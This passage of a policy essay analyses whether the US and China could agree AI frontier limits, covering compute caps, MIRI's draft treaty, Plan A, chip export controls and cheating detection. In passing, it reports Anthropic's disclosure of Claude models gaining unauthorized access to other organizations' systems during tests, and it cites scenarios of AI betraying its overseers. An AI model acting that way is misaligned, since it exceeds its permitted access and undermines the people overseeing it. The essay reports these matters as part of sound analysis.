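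American signals also contradicted each other. On 13 September, President Trump described AI's critics as "very negative forces" who raised scenarios that would not happen, and said that whoever wins the AI race "wins", according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, a Global Times report (Chen, 2026). A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the US government believes the race has a prize worth winning and that American companies are playing up the danger.

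The same report includes Anthropic's 9 September disclosure of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during tests. This disclosure is more believable than a prediction because it embarrasses the company and may expose it to legal claims. However, it also advertises how capable the models are.

Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, explains why Americans find it hard to convince Chinese analysts that they are sincere. Political analysts in Beijing use balance sheets and polls to explain what American executives and politicians do, and out of long habit they also look for a coordinated plot against China. Zhang thinks their methods are sound but often miss how wholeheartedly Americans hold their beliefs. At a summer conference in Seoul, Zhang told a well-informed Chinese attendee that Amodei wants democracies to lead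 because he thinks AI may multiply national power. The attendee found this almost too simple to be true and asked whether that was the only reason.

Chinese researchers who believe in the technology can still be suspicious of the United States. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher whose blog post spread widely in September, expects AI to match his own specialized programming within six months to a year, but writes that he especially does not want Anthropic to control AGI. People like Liu would probably take a generous American offer as a sign of hostility. The offer would then do less to convince China that AGI is valuable, so China's demands would not grow as fast as the theory predicts, but Beijing would also be less willing to sign anything.

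### Silence and editing in the Chinese press

Western observers have the reverse problem, because they often have to interpret what Chinese sources leave out. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within about two years while the United States and China race. In it, Chinese spies steal an American model and Chinese AI betrays the Communist Party.

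Chinese-language coverage in the first days was thin. One full translation had 105 views. The most prominent article, which ran on Sina Finance and The Paper, two mainstream sites, gave the scenario's timeline with everything about China removed. A video site carried a subtitled excerpt from a long interview with two of the scenario's creators, but the excerpt ended before the sections on the race with China and on AI that pursues its own goals. Outsiders could not tell whether a cautious writer, an editor or an official had made the cuts.

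The cuts look more like political caution than an effort to hide interest in AGI. The Sina article kept the forecast that AGI would arrive in July 2027, and the scenario's website stayed open to readers in China. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, users argued freely over whether the forecast was plausible, in a discussion with more than 150,000 views. Censors who regarded AGI itself as a state secret would presumably have cut the forecast first. But censors tend to act on what might mobilize large numbers of people, so they may have left this material alone only because few people were reading it.

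Silence from Chinese companies is just as hard to interpret. Lee points out that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking the rules on politically sensitive content than about future capabilities, so they have reason to say little about catastrophe whatever their engineers think. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. The results are private information in Fearon's sense, and Beijing may be able to see them while Washington cannot.

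The Party's own publications are a better guide, though still an imperfect one. Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published its November warning about human survival four days before Trump announced "joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs. The timing may have been a message to Washington. Officials read the journal for guidance, so a warning there is more awkward to abandon than a spokesperson's remark. But Xi could still easily disown it as the journal's own opinion.

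## Whether frontier limits can spare applied AI

If, as a rough guess, China puts the chance of decisive AGI at 20 percent and the United States puts it at 40, a restraint agreement can do only a little harm to ordinary business before it stops being worthwhile. A mutual freeze would gain the two countries only 4.8 points combined, so a freeze that also took 3 points of ordinary benefits from each would leave them worse off together than the race does.

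A skeptical state would therefore want terms that stop the largest models and the fastest research but leave its hospitals, factories and app developers alone. Hausenloy's proposal assumed that negotiators could draw such a line. Whether they can depends on what the limits measure and how much applied AI relies on frontier work.

### What China wants from applied AI

China's "AI Plus" policy, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), calls for the take-up of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2027 AI should also be deeply integrated into six fields that include science, industry and public services. By 2035 China should have fully entered the stage of an intelligent economy and smart society. The 90 percent refers to the spread of devices and agents, though news accounts sometimes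 present it as a share of the economy.

None of these targets requires models to reach a particular level of ability, so a country could in principle pursue them with the models it already has. To reach them, however, the same policy calls for new model architectures, more efficient ways to train and run models, better AI chips, very large computing clusters and internationally influential open-source projects, all of which frontier limits could affect. A follow-up plan for factories, the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), also aims for a globally leading open-source ecosystem, alongside 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

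### What each limit would count and cost

A ceiling on training compute limits the arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and constrains only companies that train very large models. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A hospital or machine-tool maker can usually adapt an existing model with a tiny fraction of that.

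The ceiling would quickly become less restrictive, because the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could match V3 after about a year. After three years, it could build a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with V3's methods. A country content to trail by a few years would therefore lose little, but the ceiling would give a government that fears AGI less protection each year.

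In its 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tries to define an undemanding limit on automated AI research. It suggests that governments identify the research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, it would have an incentive to move compute and staff into serving users, developing applications or making research safer. AI Plus already calls for more computing for users and more applications. The IFP also wants early policies to have little downside even if automated research and its dangers never materialize, which is the condition a skeptical government would set. A government that thought the threshold was far off would expect to give up almost nothing by accepting it.

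Whether limits on automated AI research would spare applied AI depends largely on how they define such research. The IFP separates software engineering, in which AI writes the code for experiments, from "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth trying. MiniMax already uses AI to write most of its new code for commercial reasons, so a cap on AI-written code would affect it as well as any other software company. A rule that people must choose and approve the experiments used to build stronger models would apply only to the few companies doing that work, and they could keep their coding tools.

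A freeze at current capability would be defined by what models can do and would bind the leader first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, thinks even AI frozen at today's level would transform the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did (interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*). If he is right, China could meet its 2030 adoption target under a freeze. But a freeze would hold back products that don't yet work well, such as general-purpose robots, which AI Plus also promotes. Since a model's abilities become clear only after training, negotiators would probably have to set a compute ceiling instead.

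Kokotajlo also suggests limiting the share of compute that goes to research, for example by requiring companies to use 80 percent for customers and 20 percent for research and development. A company that splits its chips evenly would have to move 30 percent of them to customers, while one that already uses 80 percent for customers would change nothing. The same percentage favors whoever has more chips, even though the rule seems ideal for a country focused on applications. Suppose American companies have 100 units of compute a year, Chinese companies have 10, and a competitive model takes 4 units to train. American companies could train one with about ten weeks of their research allowance, while Chinese companies would need two years of theirs.

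A requirement to declare data centers records how many chips there are and where they are. It doesn't forbid anything by itself, but it can burden small users if the threshold is low. The draft agreement that reports DeepSeek's compute would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Universities, hospitals and factories can own clusters that large, and some would have to move their chips into bigger data centers and use them remotely. That would suit AI Plus fairly well, since the policy already favors a national computing network and cloud services. A threshold of 10,000 chips would spare nearly all applied users. The security risk is more serious, because a rival could use a register of data centers to choose which buildings to attack.

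Pre-release testing checks a finished model for dangerous abilities. The company that wants to release the model must comply, which delays the release. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes an unpublished American system that amounts to licensing, under which Washington took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. The system exempts Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

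Chinese state media have shown some interest in testing. Before the September talks, a post by the state broadcaster CCTV asked negotiators to distinguish real security threats from technological competition and to make any rules bind American companies too. The Center also cites a Chinese proposal for joint testing, and possibly regulation, of abilities that could cause serious harm. China already has systems for assessing the security of AI and registering it with the authorities, so a testing rule would add little to its companies' costs. But, like the pre-release rules that Abiri suggested, it would not limit frontier training.

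### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Its November 2025 draft would halt progress toward superintelligence for as long as making it safe takes, potentially decades. The United States and China would jointly run the agreement, and each would have a veto. The limits on training are numerical:

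| Training run | What the draft would allow |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors both approve and the developer uses only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The 10²⁴ line is below the compute used to train some models in use in 2025, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Companies could keep running those models under monitoring and adapt them within the lower limit, which is about a thirtieth of the compute used to train V3. That would be enough for a lot of specialized work, such as teaching a model the vocabulary of Chinese tax law. The draft also provides for exemptions in areas such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and encourages research on drug discovery,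 climate modeling and robots for specific tasks.

The research rules would cause most of the damage to AI Plus. MIRI's proposal would restrict work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on AI chip design and on chip manufacturing. AI Plus calls for Chinese developers to make progress in all three. American companies would also stop improving their chips, but they start with much better ones, and China's efforts to catch up might count as restricted research. China would also need US agreement to import chipmaking equipment. So even if the Chinese government doubted that superintelligence would ever arrive, it would have to accept long-term dependence in an industry it cares about for other reasons.

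The draft would also let the two governments limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing for replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications." Modest expansion would poorly suit China, which wants AI agents almost everywhere by 2030. Running agents takes far more chips as more people use them, even if the underlying model never improves.

MIRI accepts that the agreement would forgo beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead. It thinks the restrictions on research are regrettable but necessary, because better methods would otherwise let developers build dangerous systems on hardware too small to monitor.

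### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, released on 9 July (Axios, *First look*, 2026), tries to keep far more of AI's benefits. It is a scenario, meant as a recommendation, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, arguing that people must avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth.

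In the plan described in *A short summary of AI 2040*, the United States and China first declare their compute and halt all new training, while existing models go on serving users. Training resumes after long negotiations. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains that existing companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI would still train and sell models, but in monitored data centers and under a limit on capability that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would pause development once AI is as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on safety.

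The companies would also have to publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo wants this partly because it would let other companies and countries catch up. Chinese developers mostly trail American ones, so they would gain more.

Plan A would also allow compute to keep growing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains that extra chips let developers use safer methods that need more computing, and that governments can guard chips more easily than ideas. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 percent a year in the early 2030s, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs. A government that accepted those forecasts would think it gave up almost nothing by agreeing to the deal, because even the slow path would far exceed the goals of AI Plus. A skeptical government would doubt most of the promised growth and still have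 to accept the inspections.

An economy built on applied AI could find the conditions attached to that compute especially hard to accept. To make the deal reversible, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, where they could easily be lost or destroyed if the agreement collapsed. Chinese factories might then depend on a data center in Canada that the Chinese government had promised to destroy.

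A forum critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan would let each government cripple the other's economy and gives no procedure for settling disputes before that happens. It quotes a scene from the scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress in continual learning, the step that Liang Wenfeng wants DeepSeek to take after agents. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but the Americans find it frightening. After Xi and the US president bargain and shout at each other, both countries ban it. Continual learning has huge economic value in the scenario. The ban would apply to both countries, but in this case a Chinese company would lose the most.

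The critique also expresses doubt that China would see any need for such an invasive deal. One of the plan's creators conceded in a reply that China catching up, or not realizing that trailing by a few months could be fatal, "significantly undermines our argument for why they'd want a deal." Plan A may be much better for applied AI than MIRI's draft, but the argument that China would agree to it still depends on Beijing fearing that it will lose.

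### Where the cost comes back

Applied and frontier AI use the same chips. A data center used to answer patients' questions by day could help train a model at night, so enforcing a ban on training would also require supervising machines that only serve customers. MIRI's draft would allow inspectors to slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster links than running a model does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off, so an applied business could lose its computing even if it had never trained a model.

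MIRI left the use of existing models mostly alone because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. It warned that if AI could substantially automate AI research, the rules would have to cover the use of models as well as their training. Developers have since moved a good way toward automating AI research, as Amodei's September essay made clear. An agreement signed now would therefore have to require monitoring of how people use existing models, and any company that sells coding agents would come under suspicion. Plan A proposes that publicly released models should be bad at AI research. Developers would somehow have to remove that skill without making the models worse at the ordinary programming that customers pay for.

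Exemptions for particular applications help less than they seem to. They work well for programs that read X-rays or steer cars, but the AI Plus targets also count agents, which are useful because they can do many kinds of work. Most improvements that make an agent better at handling invoices come from better general models. The limits would also restrict research that makes AI cheaper. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year, halting that progress for three years would leave developers using 27 times as much compute as they otherwise would. MIRI would also restrict research on more efficient ways to run models, so prices would fall more slowly for the clinics and factories that use them.

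Limits on open weights would also affect American and Chinese companies unequally, even if the same rule applied to both. The Center for American Progress describes open weights as a centerpiece of China's global AI strategy, while the leading American companies mostly keep their models closed. Free models attract developers abroad, and a factory can adapt one without sharing its data. Plan A advises against releasing the weights of frontier models, because secret projects could use them and anyone could remove their safeguards. Such a ban would hardly affect an American company that sells access to its models, but a Chinese company that relies on free downloads to win users would need a new business model. In the same reply, Plan A's co-creator said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban, so this may be one of the easier points to concede.

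### Which terms come closest to being cheap

Pre-release testing and a register of very large data centers would burden a state focused on applications least, but they would restrain frontier development very little. Of the terms that would restrain it substantially, the least burdensome would combine a cap on training runs, set near the size of the largest so far, with a narrow ban on AI systems directing frontier research by themselves. Companies could still use AI to write code, and scientists could still use it to look for drugs. Governments would not limit chip research, the number of chips that serve users, or the release of models well below the frontier.

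These terms might require a skeptical Chinese government to give up very little for the first few years. They would bind American laboratories sooner, because those laboratories are closer to the ceiling and have automated more of their research. That makes the package easier for Beijing to accept as equal treatment, but harder for Washington to sign.

The exemptions are also weaknesses, since unrestricted chip research would make secret training easier to hide as chips improved. The co-author who defended compute growth gave rough odds of a great future: 20 percent with no slowdown, 50 percent after ten years of crude compute caps, and 95 percent after ten years of a well-run Plan A. These are one person's guesses, and the crude caps are harsh, so the looser package described here would presumably do less. Still, a government convinced of similar odds might consider even an agreement with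 gaps quite valuable.

The ban on self-directed research would be a small sacrifice for China only while Chinese companies had no wish to do such research. Z.ai and Tencent have shown interest in self-improving AI, which suggests that this may already be changing. If self-improving AI led to better commercial products, even a government that still doubted AGI would be decisive might soon find that the ban held its companies back.

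## What the United States could trade for restraint

Even if China lost little from limits at first, it would lose more as self-improving AI led to better products, so Beijing would want something in return. In the worked example, compensation for limits on China alone falls between 5.4 and 32.4 points, but real compensation has to take the form of chips, licenses, tariffs or minerals. Some of these are worth far more to one side than to the other, and some could undo the limits they are traded for.

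### Joining two disputes

In negotiation, issue linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. Suppose relief from certain tariffs would gain China 15 points and lose the United States 8. The United States has no reason to grant the relief without a concession in return, and China has no reason to accept AI limits without the relief, since it would lose 5.4 points. If they agree to both at once, China gains 9.6 points and the United States gains 24.4. The package works because each government concedes on the subject it cares about less.

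The two countries have made such a trade before. In October 2025 China suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for motors and missiles. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In return, the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Both measures were only weeks old, so the two governments mostly traded away recent threats. A government that wins concessions by lifting a restriction has a reason to impose another before the next round of talks.

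Linking issues can also prevent or end agreements. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev made deep missile cuts depend on limits to American missile defense and got neither. The INF Treaty followed only after he dropped that condition. A linked deal is also less likely to last, because it ends when either half fails. If a trade truce and a set of AI limits each had an 80 percent chance of lasting the year, and their troubles were unrelated, the package would have a 64 percent chance. A dispute over magnets could then end training limits that both governments still wanted. Measures that need no concession in return, such as the incident channel, are probably safer outside any package.

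### What China's side asks for

The most detailed account of Chinese requests is *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which ranks them by how often and how strongly Chinese contacts raised them at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. The ranking is based on conversations rather than official positions, but no official list exists. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, acknowledges that Beijing had yet to set out a clear public agenda for the renewed dialogue.

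The contacts most often wanted Washington to remove Chinese companies from its blacklists, including those for sanctions and export controls. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, think their listings are unfair and are lobbying against them. The contacts described delisting as a goodwill signal that would be a small concession for Washington but mean a lot in Beijing. They did not ask Washington to delist Huawei, which has accepted its listing as permanent.

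Access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, came next. The contacts thought this more achievable than permission to buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. They expected China to have usable EUV machines of its own in about five years. They also offered Chinese investment in the United States and in AI infrastructure in developing countries, and restraint on the fierce price competition that alarms foreign manufacturers. Several said that tariffs had become less of a concern.

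Delisting a Chinese company would be a larger concession on some lists than on others. Some lists serve mainly to warn investors or keep companies out of government contracts, so removing Tencent from the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies would not give China more computing power. The Commerce Department's Entity List is more serious because suppliers need a license to ship American technology to the companies on it. Z.ai, which trains frontier models, has been on that list since January 2025. Removing Z.ai would help the company, although separate rules would still keep it from getting the best chips.

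Graylin and colleagues present the case for and against delisting a few non-sensitive companies. Washington could check what followed and reverse the decision, but delisting could transfer real capability in exchange for goodwill, and Beijing gives up little with each of its own offers. They accept the skeptics' view of Beijing's motives but not of the consequences, and they favor a conditional pilot. Their contacts, however, doubted that the United States would honor agreements. Washington can safely offer a concession that is easy to reverse, but Beijing will not give much in return for one.

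Access to TSMC would be a much worse concession. It would give Chinese chip designers the manufacturing they most lack, and Washington could not take back chips already made. Tariff relief gives China no AI capability, so it is the safest large concession. But if Chinese leaders care less about tariffs than they did, Washington would have to grant more relief to get the same limits.

Rare earths matter most when China has to compensate the United States, as it does in a mutual freeze with *q* at 0.1. A guaranteed supply of magnets and metals would be suitable compensation because the United States needs new deliveries every month and would quickly notice if they stopped. The guarantee would lose value as other countries opened refineries. Until then, China's ability to cut off supplies also limits how hard Washington can press it on chips.

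### American chip controls in late 2026

For years, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them abroad. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that selling computing over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese frontier training still relied largely on Blackwell-class chips, the Nvidia generation after the H200, accessed through offshore partners. Practitioners estimated that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the international leaders.

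*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers containing GB300s, a Blackwell chip, and using others in Thailand, probably to train its models. Stan (2026) noted in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

A rule that took effect on 19 November closes off much of Chinese companies' access to rented advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to a company with headquarters in China. Computing is significant at 12 million units of a standard measure of processing power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and networked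 data centers that work as one count together. Data centers already serving Chinese companies on that scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies with American headquarters.

Washington had no license to offer while renting was legal. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule that changed this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so his department now has a say in both the licenses China wants and the limits Washington might ask for.

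The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, two months after Xiao of Tsinghua University had advised against new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The meeting still produced the understanding on military decisions. Pressure therefore did not stop the two governments from agreeing on something that required little sacrifice, though nobody knows how it affected the chances of a more demanding agreement.

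There are early signs that the controls hurt Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Z.ai is behind schedule on its next flagship model, and the new rule could delay it into 2027. Part of that delay is due to American companies getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Z.ai has also adapted, releasing a model in late November with 750 billion parameters that it says matches models with two to three trillion.

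Congress was close to adding more chip measures. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed three on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval needed to attach them to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

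| Bill | Main terms |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; curbs on remote access; 30 days for Congress to block licenses for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines in China, with 150 days for allies to align their own rules |

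Washington still considers exports of the older H200 chip case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling it to China. On the day Scott gave his approval, Huang told Scott's committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, and Scott said that any such door "must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In July, Beijing had denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

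### The trouble with paying in chips

The United States could offer to sell China chips in exchange for restraint. China needs them to meet its AI Plus targets, and American companies would make money on the sale. But the same chips can train frontier models, so the deal could give China back the capability it had agreed to forgo.

In the example, the United States loses 10.8 points for every ten percentage points of winning chance that China regains. China, which doubts that AGI will decide anything, gains only 1.8 points. If chips restored all 30 percentage points that China gave up, the United States would lose its whole 32.4-point gain.

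The United States loses from the chip shipment only if China breaks the limits or leaves the agreement. Suppose that by cheating, China could recover 10 percentage points of its chance of winning with the chips it already has, and all 30 with the new ones. If China cheats, the United States would then lose 21.6 points from the shipment. If the chance of cheating is one in four, the expected loss is 5.4 points, which may be acceptable. If the chance is three in four, the expected loss is 16.2 points, and tariff relief would almost certainly be a better thing to offer.

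If chip sales erased the American lead during a mutual freeze, the United States would have only an even chance of winning the race if the freeze later collapsed. The race would then be worth −12 to the United States, compared with 9.6 today. That would give Washington a strong reason to keep a freeze going, but also a strong reason not to sign one it thought might collapse.

In theory, differing expectations of AGI make it easier for the United States to trade chips for restraint. If China truly doubts AGI, it should be happy with chips that run models well for customers but train large models badly, because it would lose only a capability it doesn't value. A refusal might mean that Beijing wants frontier training more than it admits, or only that it fears depending on American suppliers.

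### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is the largest attempt so far to trade technology for restraint. Under Article IV, members that renounce nuclear weapons keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that are able to share equipment, materials and knowledge agree to do so.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, while about 30 run nuclear power stations. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which supports members' access to civilian nuclear technology, probably deserves only part of the credit. Many members did not want a bomb, and others relied on American protection. But the treaty's success with countries that had little interest in weapons is encouraging for a deal with a state skeptical of AGI, since a modest offer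 may be enough to persuade a state to give up something it does not much want.

Supplying technology also gave the suppliers leverage, because the countries that received it had more to lose. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium for weapons. The United States threatened to hold up support for South Korea's power reactors and reconsider its alliance with Seoul, and South Korea dropped the plan.

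Nuclear cooperation has failed in ways that match the difficulty with chips. India, which never joined the NPT, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation but could not take the reactor back, and India was still running it decades later. Iran joined the treaty and has long cited Article IV to defend uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for either a power station or a bomb. In 2003 inspectors found that Iran had hidden nuclear work from them for years.

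Suppliers responded by continuing to sell power reactors and fuel but becoming very reluctant to sell enrichment or plutonium plants, which they considered too dangerous to share. They could do this because fuel for most power stations contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, whereas a bomb normally needs about 90 percent. No comparable gap separates chips that run AI models for customers from chips that train them, so an AI version of Article IV would have to create one by other means.

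### Safer ways to pay in chips

The United States could deliver its concessions in stages. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The suppliers were to hold back the key nuclear parts until inspectors had accounted for the country's past nuclear work. The reactors fell years behind schedule and were still under construction when the deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Because of the staging, North Korea received oil but never a working reactor. However, the delays also gave it a reason to complain about American good faith.

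Staged deliveries of chips would give China a reason to comply only until the last shipment. Renting out computing power avoids this problem because the supplier can cut off access at any time. Remote access, which McGuire lists among the loopholes that Washington should close, may therefore be the safest concession to offer. Instead of lifting the November rule, Washington could license particular data centers in, say, Malaysia to serve Chinese customers for as long as China kept to its limits.

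China would value chips rented abroad less than chips it owned. A hospital system or a power company would hesitate to depend on a data center that a foreign government could close, and sending patients' records abroad would raise legal and political problems. Beijing will therefore want more computing power in exchange for restraint if Washington can easily cut off access.

The United States could also supply chips or rented computing only for inference, the running of finished models, which would be particularly useful to China. Graylin and colleagues judge that a Huawei system linking up to 8,192 chips is a workable, though expensive, way to increase training capacity but does much less to reduce the cost of answering each user. Moonshot looked for computing in Europe mainly for inference, though it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot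 reportedly looked at European data centers*.

Selling China chips that can do only inference could still increase its training capacity, because buyers could move their inference work to the new chips and train on the ones they already own. Suppose a Chinese company has 10,000 chips, with 6,000 serving customers and 4,000 training models. If the United States supplies 6,000 inference-only chips, the company can use them to serve its customers and train on all 10,000 of its own, two and a half times as many as before. An inference-only sale therefore needs a separate limit on the buyer's other chips.

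Selling China inference chips in exchange for restraint would do little to limit automated AI research. AI agents that write code and plan experiments are finished models, so they can run on chips sold for inference. These chips are therefore a sensible thing to offer in exchange for a cap on training runs, but not for a ban on self-directed AI research.

Monitored chips would help to enforce either kind of limit. Faisal reports that Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for American audits, and the Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. But knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is computing. Beijing has already objected to monitored chips. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied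 that the chip had any.

Requiring China to return its chips after a breach, or shutting them down remotely, would give limited protection. A government that has decided to cheat will not return its chips, and engineers who have the chips might disable a remote switch. Even if the switch worked perfectly, China would keep any model it had already trained and could run it on Huawei chips. The protection depends on how much training China could finish before anyone noticed, so a small number of chips with good monitoring is safer than a large number with a strong penalty.

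Some concessions are small enough that these problems hardly matter. Several Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing, and that Washington would supply more if it cared about safety. The argument is self-serving, but the United States could answer it by licensing a modest amount of rented computing power for safety tests, under supervision.

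### Trading or pressing

McGuire would keep chips out of the negotiations. He thinks Beijing's attitude to AI safety could change if the United States loosens chip controls and hopes that China behaves well, if it tightens them to widen the American lead, or if it waits for an AI disaster that frightens China into cooperating. He considers only the second responsible. He thinks any dialogue should cover safety alone, because China treats such talks as a way to obtain technology. The agreement he hopes for later would attract China by putting modest limits on American AI, so Washington would eventually have to accept the restraint it now rejects.

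In the worked example, a deal that limits only China and splits the gain evenly leaves the United States 13.5 points better off. Controls that raised the US chance of winning from 70 to 82.5 percent would be worth the same without any Chinese promise, so pressure is the better choice if it would raise that chance further. Pressure looks better still if China might cheat. But a US government that mainly fears AI itself would need a mutual agreement instead of either policy.

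The best argument for trading is that chip controls will lose value. Graylin and colleagues cite congressional projections that China will make chips equivalent to the H200 in 2028. They think the controls do real damage, but that Chinese companies have organized themselves around scarcity, so further tightening achieves less. Critics add that the workarounds the controls provoke are permanent, even though Washington can revise its rules at any time. On this view, the United States should sell while it has something China cannot make. Supporters of pressure can answer that Moonshot's reported fears show how valuable the remaining gaps in the controls were, and that closing them may keep China dependent for longer.

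So far Washington has neither traded its export controls for restraint nor applied them consistently. When President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, he asked for a quarter of the revenue but not for limits on Chinese AI. If the AI OVERWATCH Act becomes law this month, he won't be able to offer Blackwell chips until about the middle of 2028, and Congress will have 30 days to block any sale of slightly weaker chips. He could still offer tariff relief and delisting. The ban might help him bargain, since he could tell Xi that only a demanding agreement would persuade Congress to lift it. But Congress would have to be willing to lift it, and Graylin and colleagues doubt that the United States has a domestic coalition that could sustain even a technical arrangement with China.

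## Whether cheating could be detected in time

Washington would gain very little from offering chips, tariff relief or delisting if Chinese laboratories kept training frontier models in secret. A country that kept to a mutual freeze while its rival cheated would also be worse off than if both had kept racing. Each country's expectations of AGI affect how much it wants to cheat and how much inspection it will accept.

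### The convinced state is tempted most

In the worked example, with *q* at 0.1, suppose a country that secretly breaks a mutual freeze is certain to win if AGI proves decisive, in which case it expects 70 points. The United States puts the chance that AGI proves decisive at 60 percent, so it values cheating at 42 points. China puts the chance at 10 percent, so it values cheating at 7. If hiding a frontier program took 10 points off these values, China would not bother, while the United States would still expect to come out 32 ahead. China would be tempted once its estimate passed about 14 percent, which is below the rough guess of 20 percent for late 2026.

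By its own beliefs about AGI, Washington therefore has more to gain from breaking a freeze than Beijing does. American debate usually assumes the opposite. Dodge and Hochberg, for example, argue that Beijing could evade a treaty more easily. Both points can be true, because the government with more to gain from cheating may be less able to do it.

Beliefs also affect how willing each country is to fund or host inspections. By their own estimates, the United States would lose 66 points if China broke the freeze and won, while China would lose only 11 if the United States did. China therefore has little reason to fund inspectors in American data centers or to tolerate foreign ones in its own. If hosting them set China back 8 points through exposed secrets and inconvenience, it would refuse the freeze, because it would gain only 5.6 points from one.

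Some people may pursue AGI even if their government is skeptical of it. DeepSeek's founder is committed to AGI whatever the Politburo thinks, and an army or security service may be more convinced than the political leadership. A skeptical government might also supervise its laboratories loosely because it thinks they are doing nothing dangerous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers secret state projects, established companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and rogue academics as possible violators. Of these, only the secret state projects need officials who believe in them.

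### Gan's response window

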